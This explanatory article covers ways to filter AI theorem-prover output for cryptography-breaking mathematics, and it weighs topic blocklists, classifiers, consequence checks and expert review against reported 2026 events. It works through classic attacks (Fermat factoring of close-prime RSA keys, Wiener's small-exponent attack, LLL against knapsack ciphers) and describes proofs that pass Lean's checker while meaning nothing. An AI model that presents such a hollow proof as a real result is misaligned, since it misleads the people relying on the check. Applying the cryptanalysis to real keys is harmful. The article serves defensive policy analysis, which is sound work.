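# Filtering the output of automated theorem provers for hazardous mathematics

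## What a filter on a theorem prover has to decide

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that produces mathematical proofs. The first ones appeared in the 1950s and followed fixed rules. Today's provers are usually AI models, and a separate program often checks their output. Mathematicians use provers to work on open problems, and engineers use them to show that a chip or a piece of software does what its designers intended. Nearly all of this output is harmless, but some could be dangerous because the ciphers that protect messages and payments depend on a few mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A quick method for solving one of them would let someone read other people's private messages. In December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet.

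An output filter is any step between a prover's result and its release that can pass, hold or block the result. Sorting results by subject is an unreliable way to filter them, because two theorems on the same subject can have opposite effects on a cipher's security, and a theorem that never mentions ciphers can help to break one.

### What a prover produces

Every result has a statement (the claim) and a proof (the argument for it). Some also contain an algorithm, a procedure that a computer can run. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The input is an unproved statement in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. One AI agent sketches an argument in ordinary language, splits it into intermediate claims and writes Lean code for each. Another agent compiles the file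 and accepts it only if it has no errors or gaps. The output is a statement and a checked proof, and it includes an algorithm only if the statement was about one.

Other provers produce more text per result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a readable manuscript, a Lean certificate and the model's narration of its own thinking for each of ten open problems. A filter would have to check all three, since the narration could contain a useful idea that the finished proof left out. It would probably also have to handle many results, because OpenAI put the computation cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

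Algorithms and concrete objects are easier to assess than general theorems because someone can run or test them. However, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems, that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement and have no object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program could test. For those problems, someone still has to work out what follows from the theorem.

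When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. But the statement may not mean what its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* stresses. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with Comparator, a tool that requires the prover's statement to match a trusted copy exactly, rejects any unapproved axiom and runs the proof through the kernel again. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a kernel bug, fixed in that release, through which a malicious program could get any theorem accepted, including false ones, even with Comparator in use.

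Bugs of that kind are rare. Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are more common. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* gives an example in which a challenge leaves a blank for the answer and requires a proof that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof valid but worthless. Real cases are subtler. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a problem about "density" where a proving agent disproved the claim under one reading of the word and proved it under another, while a third reading stayed open. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that the pass rates reported for provers mix up valid proofs, faithful statements and statements with no real content.

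For a filter concerned with codebreaking, the most awkward gap is running time, because an attack on a cipher matters only if it finishes soon enough to be useful. *CSLib* (2026), a project to build a computer science library in Lean, found just one earlier effort to formalize the complexity of algorithms in Lean systematically. Such work is easy to get wrong. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) reports on a Lean development whose first definitions failed to tie running time to any machine. Lean accepted the theorems, although several of them had no complexity content. Even a sound bound on running time counts abstract steps, and *CrossCheck I* (2026), which proves such bounds in Lean, lists as a hypothesis that each step takes one unit of time. A Lean certificate attached to a new factoring algorithm would therefore probably establish that the factors are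 right, but not whether the algorithm can find them in a practical amount of time.

An attacker does not need the certificate either, because one division is enough to check a factor that a method returns. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, remarks that people can factor numbers quite well without proving that their method works in general. The running-time estimate he gives for the main methods of the 1970s was a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. A filter that examined only finished proofs would have let those methods through.

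### Five problems behind common ciphers

In cryptography, a hardness assumption is the belief that a problem would take too much computation to solve. These assumptions are unproved, which is the main reason *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives for preparing alternatives. Five problems recur in the cases.

Integer factoring is the task of finding the primes that multiply to a given number. A user of RSA, a cipher from 1977, publishes a number N that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can compute the private key. Forecasts of how long factoring will take have been badly wrong. Pomerance recalls that a 1970s magazine column estimated that a 129-digit challenge number would be safe for 40 quadrillion years, and that it was factored in 1994. N is now usually 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits.

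Elliptic-curve signatures, which authenticate websites and Bitcoin payments, rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, and adding a point P to itself k times is quick even when k is enormous. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover k from P and the result. At the common 256-bit size, this takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers with the best published methods. A large quantum computer would solve both this problem and factoring quickly, using a method Peter Shor found in 1994.

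That prospect led to ciphers that use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions it is hard to find the grid's shortest vectors or the grid point nearest to a given location. Two American standards from 2024 rely on such problems, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

An isogeny is a structure-preserving map between two elliptic curves. Some ciphers publish a pair of curves and keep the map between them secret. One of these, SIKE, had passed the first rounds of the American standards process before a 2022 attack broke it in about an hour on an ordinary PC.

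Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a formula true. No common cipher is based on SAT, but an attacker can rewrite almost any cipher as a SAT formula with the key bits as the unknowns, so a fast method for solving all formulas would break nearly all ciphers. Engineers also solve SAT problems every day to check chip designs and draw up timetables.

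Work on these subjects often favours the defender. One of OpenAI's ten results shows that the closest vector problem, which is to find the grid point nearest a given point, is hard in general to solve even roughly. That does not help a codebreaker. Breen and colleagues used their prover with cryptographers to verify a measure of how well a matrix mixes data inside a cipher, and with physicists to verify a bound used in quantum key distribution. The work with cryptographers exposed a gap in the informal argument. A filter that held everything about ciphers or lattices would hold all three.

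### Faster in the limit, faster at the key size

Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by how its running time grows as the input size increases without limit. A cipher in use has a key of fixed size, so an algorithm that is better by this measure may be no faster at breaking the cipher.

A better bound on an algorithm's running time doesn't establish that the algorithm is faster at a given input size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) gives a new method for finding the smallest connected set of nodes in a network such that every other node has a neighbour in the set. For a network of n nodes, the best earlier method that used little memory took time proportional to 1.8619ⁿ, and the new one takes 1.6991ⁿ. Both figures omit factors that grow only as a power of n, which is normal practice. At n = 100, the new bound is smaller by a factor of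 about 9,400, but the figures don't show how large the omitted factors are. If the new method's omitted factor were larger by n³, which is a million at n = 100, the new method would be slower until n reached about 170.

A filter must judge improvements at a fixed size with the same care. According to Pomerance, when the number field sieve factored a 130-digit challenge number in 1996, it took about 15 per cent of the time that the previous best method would have needed. Near the limit of what computers can do, a sevenfold speed-up determines whether a number can be factored. If a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, the same speed-up still leaves more than 2¹²⁵ steps, which is too many to threaten the key. To judge a speed-up, a filter therefore needs the size of a real key and the time the best known attack takes.

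### The three filters and where they sit

The simplest design is a topic blocklist, which rejects any output on named subjects, such as integer factoring or lattices. It is easy to run and predictable, and nobody has to understand the proof.

The next design checks each result automatically, in one of two ways. A relevance classifier is a trained model that scores whether a text bears on a hazard such as codebreaking. It can pick out a factoring method even if the author avoided the word "factoring". But a proof that a cipher is secure bears on codebreaking as much as an attack does, so a high score can't distinguish them. A consequence check automatically tries to use the new result against named systems, to see whether an attack then takes less computation. It needs a target list that gives each system's key sizes and the computation required by the best known attack. Codebreaking suits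 this kind of test because, as AI Frontiers observes, an attack either recovers the key or fails to. However, the test is only this clear when the attack can be run to the end. If a result reduces an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁰, no computer can finish it, so the check has to use smaller keys and extrapolate, or rely on an estimate.

Expert review lets human specialists decide whether, when and in what form to publish a result. They can recognise an old idea in new notation, and they have options between release and suppression, such as warning a manufacturer first. But there are few such specialists. AI Frontiers counts about 2,300 submissions in 2025 to the main archive for cryptography papers and infers that there are a few thousand active researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred work on any one family of the newer ciphers.

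Each design can be applied to the prompt, to the output, before publication, or at more than one of these points. Blocking a prompt saves the computation and prevents the prover from producing hazardous text. But a prompt filter can examine only the question, and an innocent question can have a dangerous answer. An output filter can examine the whole result, but it has only seconds or minutes to decide if a user is waiting. A filter before publication can take weeks, but it works only while the developer alone holds the result, since a customer who already has the text can post it anywhere. Blocklists and classifiers can be used at all three points. A consequence check needs a result to test, so it cannot be used on the prompt. Expert review is too slow for anything except publication and the few outputs that another filter has already held.

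All of these filters make two kinds of error: false positives, where they block or hold a harmless result, and misses, where they let a hazardous one through. How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of all results that are hazardous, which is surely small, although nobody has measured it. Suppose, as an invented but plausible case, that 10 of 10,000 results are hazardous, and that a filter catches 9 of them but wrongly holds 5 per cent of the harmless results. It holds about 500 harmless results along with the 9 hazardous ones, and misses the tenth. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the held results are hazardous. Nearly all the results held by a filter that sounds accurate can therefore be harmless, and anyone who wants experts to review them has to find enough experts for about 500 results.

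### Fermat's method through all three

An old factoring trick is enough to show how the designs work. In a school contest around 1960, Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051. He looked for a trick, gave up, started dividing by small primes and ran out of time. The trick was to write 8051 as a difference of squares, 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Pierre de Fermat described the general method in a letter of 1643. If a is the midpoint between two primes p and q, and b is the distance from a to either of them, then their product N equals a² − b². The first guess for a is the square root of N, rounded up. If a² − N is a perfect square, its root is b and the factors are a − b and a + b. If not, the next guess is one larger. For 8051 the square root is about 89.7, so the first guess is 90, which succeeds. The number of guesses grows with the gap between the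 primes. Since a² − N = b², the distance from √N up to a is b²/(a + √N), which for close primes is roughly (p − q)²/(8√N).

Suppose a prover had just produced this method and nobody had seen it before. A blocklist containing "integer factoring" would stop a write-up under that name. But the same mathematics could be titled "every odd composite number is a difference of two squares", with a procedure for finding the squares, and pass as elementary algebra. Adding "differences of squares" to the list would catch this version but also block much of the school syllabus. The label is also too coarse to separate a weak method from a strong one. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik relaxed Fermat's condition and looked for two squares whose difference is any multiple of N. For N = 2041, he could take 46, 47, 49 and 51, square each, subtract N, and get 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but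 their product is, and a short calculation then gives the factor 13. According to Pomerance, most modern factoring algorithms are built on this change, but any list of topics would put Fermat's method and Kraitchik's under the same heading.

A consequence check gives a more exact answer. The American standard for RSA keys requires the two primes of a 2,048-bit key to differ by more than 2⁹²⁴. According to the source code of the programming language Go, which implements the rule, randomly chosen primes break it with probability 2⁻⁹⁷. At the smallest gap allowed, the formula above gives around 2⁸²¹ guesses, too many to carry out. But *Fermat Attack on RSA*, a web page by the security researcher Hanno Böck, reports that 100 guesses reliably factor a 2,048-bit number whose primes differ by up to 2⁵¹⁷, and that the first guess almost always suffices up to 2⁵¹⁴. The check therefore shows that the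 method breaks only RSA keys whose primes are close together. Rating the method by worst-case running time would have missed this danger, because in its worst cases it is far slower than trial division.

The target list determines whether the check raises an alarm. The result passes if the list contains only RSA as the standard defines it, but not if the list also contains keys from devices in use, because some of those keys are weak. *Fermat Factorization in the Wild* (Böck, 2023) describes what amounts to a consequence check against the second kind of list, in which Böck applied a method almost four centuries old to large collections of public keys. Internet scans from late 2021 yielded 155 vulnerable certificates (files that tie a public key to a device or website), nearly all apparently from Fuji Xerox printers. A log of more than six billion certificates yielded 35 more, with 17 distinct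 keys between them, some from Canon printers. In every one of these keys, the two primes were consecutive, which happens when software picks a random number and takes the next prime as p and the one after that as q. Both printer makers used the same cryptographic module from Rambus, and MITRE published *CVE-2022-26320* (2022), the public record of the flaw, in March 2022.

The weak certificates dated from 2020 or later, and Böck found none in older scans. The same check with the same target list would probably have returned nothing in 2019, although Fermat's theorem was the same then. A filter that tests each result only once, on the day it appears, therefore cannot catch a hazard that a carelessly made product creates later.

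An expert would know that Fermat's method has been in print since the seventeenth century, so blocking it would protect nobody. It is more useful to decide who should hear about the weak keys, and in what order. Böck reported the flaw to Fujifilm and Canon and told the issuers of two certificates that were still valid, who quickly revoked them. He also shared his code with certificate authorities, some of which now test for such keys before issuing certificates. Rambus and Fujifilm released updates. Specialists already knew that close primes were fatal to RSA, but Böck could find no earlier report in the scientific literature of software that generated them. Even an expert reviewer in 2021 would therefore have had good grounds to call Fermat's method a historical curiosity, although the affected printers were already in offices.

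## A list of restricted topics at OpenAI in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The Information made the instruction public on 30 November in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The instruction resembled a topic blocklist, but it applied to what staff could ask the models rather than to the models' answers.

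### What Chen restricted

OpenAI has neither confirmed the report nor released the message. The restricted topics reportedly included lattice problems, integer factoring, discrete logarithms and SAT, but the evidence is good only for lattices. According to the Free Press Journal, Stephanie Palazzolo, who broke the story, named lattice cryptography as one of the areas Chen had asked researchers not to prompt the models about. The public summary from The Information lists no topics and describes the forbidden problems only by their possible consequences. Following such a rule takes human judgment, so a program that enforces it would need more definite criteria. A developer writing a list would probably choose these four topics anyway, because a fast enough method for any of them would threaten widely used ciphers.

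In his message, Chen told staff to "tread carefully". He compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of the web. Security researchers had used AI models to find the flaws, and in October some organisations took their sites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged. Chen thought a break in cryptography could do even more damage and could "melt the internet".

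OpenAI continued its cryptography work, but it reportedly put internal research on breaking encryption on a "need to know" basis and barred staff from asking the models about cryptography or using them for open-ended projects of their own. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that OpenAI declined to comment and that it is unclear which teams the rule covers. None of these accounts mentions an exemption for defensive work, such as proving a cipher secure.

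### A rule for prompts

The instruction applies before the prover runs, so a researcher who asked about polynomials or graphs and got a result useful for attacking a cipher would not have broken any rule. The ban on open-ended research narrows this gap a little. The model chooses its own sub-problems in an open-ended run, so nobody can vet the questions in advance, and a rule about prompts has to forbid such runs to cover them.

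The rule also applied only to staff. On 23 November, about a week after Chen's message, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for connecting a network as cheaply as possible. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's models. Their subject was harmless, but the rule would not have applied to them even if they had been working on factoring. OpenAI has also released models that anyone can download, and the Free Press Journal observes that an outsider who uses one of them to find a flaw can either report it privately or post it. Other advances need no AI. A researcher named Lu holds the record for factoring an RSA number and apparently set it without the AI methods behind many recent results, according to Scientific American.

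A list of forbidden topics can also reveal information. Chen's message reached a reporter within about two weeks, and anyone who read that lattices were off limits could reasonably wonder what OpenAI knew about them. A general ban on work that might break cryptography reveals less but is harder to apply.

### The NSA's request and the withheld findings

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small, dedicated team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the New York Times report, which relied on unnamed sources. Neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed the request. By 4 December the request was reportedly some weeks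 old, and it predated the online rumours of a broken cipher, so it may have been close in time to Chen's instruction. Whether one led to the other is not publicly known.

A real result apparently prompted the request. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the request followed a discovery separate from the lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, and saw no immediate danger. An Axios column, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.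 The government asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement about the weaknesses found in tests of unreleased models. The companies said that their researchers had made the discoveries separately, and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect the new American standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They promised stronger safeguards on their commercial and internal models, to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

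That promise goes further than Chen's instruction because it covers customers and concerns what a model contributes as well as what someone asks. But the companies did not explain how the safeguards would work, and their target is difficult because "new attacks on widely used cryptography" is a consequence. A safeguard that detects only the subject will also stop people who are defending a cipher. The companies also still need models that can attack ciphers, since they defended testing for such abilities before release in the statement. AFP took this as a sign that the tests were continuing despite the NSA's reported request (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

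Outsiders cannot tell whether the four topics would have covered the withheld findings. The statement rules out the new lattice standards, and Faisal relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise 2,048-bit RSA. The findings could still concern elliptic curves, which would fall under discrete logarithms, or ciphers that are not named in any of the four topics. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. That could be part of the general move to newer ciphers.

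### Slowing research or only its disclosure

The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers were already worried in October, when OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results at once. The main argument for restricting the research is that it gains time. PHP's maintainers could ship a patch themselves, but a cipher is built into devices and software all over the world, and their owners have to coordinate any change. Banks, for example, must test a fix with their payment processors. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to replace their own vulnerable ciphers, before they brought the work forward to the first half of 2027. Replacing a cipher also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. Attackers can store them now and read them once they have a method for breaking the cipher,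 a risk that EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) describes. Each year without such a method therefore gives old secrets time to lose their value and allows more new messages to be sent with stronger ciphers.

Restricting the topic also protects against theft, since nobody can steal a method that hasn't been found. According to the Axios column, intelligence officials feared that China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Each researcher who tries the problem independently adds transcripts and partial results that a thief could copy, so a small team is easier to guard. Restriction may also be unusually practical here, because if breaking encryption takes a large, deliberate effort, a research chief can decline to fund it. Axios reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could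 with enough computation.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing mathematical discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports responsible disclosure and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But people trust a cipher because many others have tried in public to break it and failed, and if honest researchers don't look for an attack, others can still find it. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, although her argument doesn't depend on it.

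The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, that this was a particularly good time for such research. The world is replacing its old public-key ciphers, and standards bodies are still choosing among new ones, so a flaw found now does much less harm than one found after everybody has switched. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that such ciphers rely on, leaving nothing to switch to.

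Goldwasser supports the part of Chen's instruction that controls disclosure, the "need to know" rule, but opposes the ban on prompts because it slows discovery, at least outside the chosen group. Who is right depends mostly on how far ahead the American companies are. If a rival would reach the same result within months, a pause gives up the defenders' head start and gains little. If the lead is several years, a pause gives them time to replace the ciphers. The withheld findings partly support Goldwasser's view, because they prompted the official warnings of early December, and a complete ban in the summer might have prevented both the findings and the warnings. But the companies also chose to keep the methods secret, which fits her views on disclosure only if somebody independent can eventually examine the work. A small team that answers to the NSA would continue discovery, but without the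 open scrutiny that she credits for the strength of modern ciphers.

### The four topics against seven kinds of cipher

A developer could turn the four topics into an automatic blocklist, whatever Chen's exact wording was. To be useful, the list would have to cover the ciphers now in use and those that may replace them.

| Cipher | What an attacker must do | Do the four topics cover it? |
|---|---|---|
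| RSA | Factor the product of two primes | Yes, under factoring |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | Find a discrete logarithm | Yes, by name |
| ML-KEM | Solve a problem on lattices with extra algebraic structure | Yes, under lattices |
| AES | Recover the key from a scrambling procedure | Only through SAT |
| Hash-based signatures | Reverse a one-way scrambling function | Only through SAT |
| Code-based encryption | Remove random errors from an encoded message | Only through SAT |
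| Isogeny schemes | Find a hidden map between two curves | Only through SAT |

Four of the seven rows have no entry of their own. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data since 2001, doesn't rest on one famous problem, so work against it rarely matches a listed topic. In Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, a model called Mythos improved the best attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800 by eliminating one of the guesses an attacker must make. The result threatens no real system, but a filter for lattices, factoring or discrete logarithms would have passed it because it came from the inner workings of the cipher. The idea that broke the isogeny cipher SIKE in 2022 came from the geometry of curves, so the filter would have passed it too.

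The gaps affect the fallback options most. In 2025 the American standards agency, NIST, chose the code-based scheme HQC as a backup to ML-KEM because it relies on different mathematics. Hash-based signatures are bulky, but they appeal to people who distrust lattices. A group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers recommended standardising more designs based on varied mathematics, so the list will probably fall further behind. Adding "error-correcting codes" to it would block work on mobile phones and data storage, and adding "isogenies" would block a good deal of number theory.

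Mathematics outside the list can break even the ciphers the list covers. An RSA user publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. N is the product of the primes p and q, and ed = 1 + kφ, where φ = (p − 1)(q − 1) and k is a whole number. Since φ is close to N, the fraction k/d is close to e/N. In 1990 Michael Wiener pointed out that if d is small enough, k/d must be among the best simple approximations to e/N, which an elementary procedure called a continued fraction produces quickly.

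If N = 90,581 and e = 17,993, then e/N is about 0.1986. The first useful approximation is 1/5, so k = 1 and d = 5, which gives φ = 5 × 17,993 − 1 = 89,964. The primes have sum p + q = N − φ + 1 = 618 and product 90,581, so they are 239 and 379. A prompt asking for the simplest fractions near 17,993/90,581 would match none of the four topics. This attack works only when d is far too small, and careful software avoids such values, but prompts for unknown attacks would also look like harmless mathematics.

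A more extreme example comes from a hoax. According to thezvi, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed on 4 December that there was a proof of P = BQP, and Chen had to deny it. The equation means that an ordinary computer can quickly solve any problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly, including factoring and discrete logarithms. A real proof might therefore lead to attacks on both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but the list does not include comparisons of the two kinds of computer.

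### Why SAT and "lattice" catch so much

SAT seems to fill the gaps in the table, since an attacker can write almost any cipher as a SAT formula, but it would also cover nearly everything else. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that if a problem's solutions are easy to check, a computer can quickly rewrite the problem as a SAT formula. Such problems include packing lorries and designing circuits as well as recovering keys. Mathematicians also use SAT programs directly. In 2016 three researchers used one to prove that any two-colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 contains some a, b and c of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². Lean itself comes with a SAT solver, which one of its commands calls to prove facts about binary numbers, so a prover barred from using SAT would lose one of its own tools.

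A theoretical advance on SAT would not necessarily break anything either. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes this point about P versus NP, the question of whether finding solutions is much harder than checking them. Even if the two were equally easy in theory, the effect on ciphers would depend on how efficiently anyone could solve the problems. Suppose an algorithm solved every SAT formula with n variables in n¹⁰ steps, which would prove that P equals NP. For a formula with 10,000 variables, a plausible size for a cipher, it would need 10⁴⁰ steps, about 30 times the work of trying every 128-bit AES key.

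"Lattice" causes a different difficulty because it has several meanings. Physicists simulate particles on a lattice of points in space and time. Logicians use the word for a kind of ordered set, which compilers use to analyse programs. A relevance classifier could learn to separate these meanings from codebreaking. The cryptographic sense is harder to isolate because the same grids describe crystals and dense packings of spheres, and number theorists use them to study whole-number solutions of equations. One standard way to describe an elliptic curve over the complex numbers is as a plane folded up along a lattice.

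Within cryptography, the topic covers defence as well as attack. The restriction would have stopped OpenAI's August proof about the closest vector problem and all four of Anthropic's lattice papers, three of which increased the company's confidence in a class of lattice ciphers.

### Five results from the autumn of 2026

AI systems produced or helped with several celebrated results that autumn, and five of those results can serve as a small test for false positives. If the filter applies the list narrowly, blocking only requests for faster ways to factor, find discrete logarithms, solve lattice problems or solve SAT, all five pass. If it blocks any text that draws substantially on one of those subjects, it probably blocks three, none of which is known to weaken a cipher.

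The clearest false positive would be the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October. Scott Aaronson explained in his post *The Mathocalypse* that it makes even slightly better approximations to many optimisation problems NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving SAT. One such problem is to satisfy as many clauses of a simple SAT formula as possible. The proof therefore refers to SAT throughout, but it shows that problems are hard and gives no way to solve them. It also doesn't guarantee the security of any cipher, because it concerns only the worst cases, while a cipher needs its typical keys to be hard to find.

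Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, posted on 2 December, would probably trigger the list's entry for factoring. Every whole number splits into primes in exactly one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and a class group measures how badly. Papers on class groups therefore discuss factorisation constantly. They also have a real link to codebreaking, since a few proposed ciphers depend on the difficulty of computing the size of a particular class group. But the conjecture predicts how often different class groups occur across a family of number systems, and knowing these frequencies does not tell an attacker the size of the group that protects a particular key.

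A broad filter might also hold searches for elliptic curves of high rank, because they involve both elliptic curves and lattices. A curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all its points with fractional coordinates. Quanta Magazine reported that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. A record for high rank doesn't help a codebreaker, but an expert might want to check briefly, because in 1998 Joseph Silverman proposed an attack on elliptic-curve ciphers that moved the problem to curves with fractional coordinates and depended on their rank. His attack needed curves of unusually low rank, and he and others soon showed that it would not work.

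The algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song would pass under either reading. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network, in time proportional to the size of the network. It should pass because earlier methods were already nearly that fast and no common cipher depends on the problem being hard.

The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November, would probably pass too, because the distribution of prime numbers is not one of the four topics. The truth of the hypothesis alone does not help an attacker break RSA, although many people expect a proof to endanger it. An attacker could already have run a factoring method that assumed the hypothesis and checked the factors by multiplying them. A new technique in the proof could still matter, and someone would have to read the proof to find out.

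## A polynomial-factoring algorithm that broke knapsack ciphers

*Factoring Polynomials with Rational Coefficients* (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982) gave a fast way to write a polynomial as a product of simpler ones, as in x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). One step of the method, now called LLL after its inventors' initials, finds short vectors in any lattice. Within months cryptographers were using it to break knapsack ciphers, which had looked like serious rivals to RSA.

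### Why factoring polynomials needs short vectors

The method first factors the polynomial modulo a small prime p, which means keeping only the remainder when each coefficient is divided by p. Older algorithms already did this quickly. The method then refines one of the resulting factors until it is correct modulo a large power of p. With coefficients as coordinates, the polynomials divisible by this refined factor, modulo the same power, form a lattice. One of them is the true factor, which has small coefficients because it divides the original polynomial, so it is an unusually short vector in the lattice.

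A lattice has many bases, or sets of vectors that generate all its points. The vectors in a typical basis are long and nearly parallel. LLL improves a basis with two operations. It subtracts whole-number multiples of earlier vectors from later ones to bring them closer to right angles. It also compares neighbouring vectors, ignoring any part that lies along the vectors before the pair, and swaps them if the later one's squared length is less than three quarters of the earlier one's. In a lattice with whole-number coordinates, each swap cuts a certain positive whole number by more than a quarter, so the swaps must stop.

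In n dimensions, the first vector LLL returns is at most √(2ⁿ⁻¹) times as long as the shortest one. This factor is 4 in five dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 101, but LLL usually does far better than this bound. Mathematicians had long known how to find short vectors in two dimensions, and van Hoeij's *Solving problems with the LLL algorithm* describes LLL as the first efficient method for any number of dimensions.

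### The Merkle–Hellman cipher

The knapsack problem, or subset-sum problem, is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. In general it is NP-complete, like SAT, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on it in 1978. The public key is a list of numbers called weights, one for each bit of the message, and the sender encrypts the message by adding up the weights whose bits are 1.

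The receiver needs a secret that makes the problem easy. She starts with a list in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 3, 8, 14, 29. Anyone can find which numbers in such a list add up to a given total by repeatedly taking the largest number that fits. To disguise the list, she multiplies each number by a secret multiplier, here 21, and takes the remainder after dividing by a secret modulus, here 67. The public weights are 63, 34, 26 and 6.

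To send the bits 0111, the sender transmits 34 + 26 + 6 = 66. An eavesdropper who takes the largest weight that fits chooses 63 and has 3 left over, which no remaining weight fits. The receiver multiplies 66 by 16 and divides by 67, leaving remainder 51. This reverses the multiplication by 21 because 21 × 16 leaves remainder 1 on division by 67. Since 51 = 29 + 14 + 8, she recovers the bits 0111.

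A realistic key had about 100 weights of roughly 200 bits each. In *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, Odlyzko estimates that the cipher could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus, a size people then thought secure.

### Reading the message from a lattice

Lagarias and Odlyzko (1985), in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems*, showed how to attack a knapsack without looking for the receiver's secret. For the example, they would write down five vectors:

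1. (1, 0, 0, 0, −63)
2. (0, 1, 0, 0, −34)
3. (0, 0, 1, 0, −26)
4. (0, 0, 0, 1, −6)
5. (0, 0, 0, 0, 66)

The sum of the last four is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), which is the message followed by a zero. The eavesdropper doesn't know which vectors to add, but she knows that the answer is very short, because it contains only zeros and ones. Most other combinations leave a large number in the last place. She can therefore look for a short vector by replacing long vectors with shorter combinations:

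| Step | New vector |
|---|---|
| Add vector 1 to vector 5 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) |
| Subtract vectors 2 and 3 from vector 1 | (1, −1, −1, 0, −3) |
| Add the new vector 5 to vector 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1, −3) |
| Subtract the new vector 1 from vector 4 | (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) |

LLL follows a fixed rule and might take different steps, but it uses the same kind of subtraction. With four weights, trying all 16 messages would be just as easy. With 100 weights there are 2¹⁰⁰ messages, but the number of LLL steps grows only as a power of the input size.

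### Shamir's break and the attacks that used LLL

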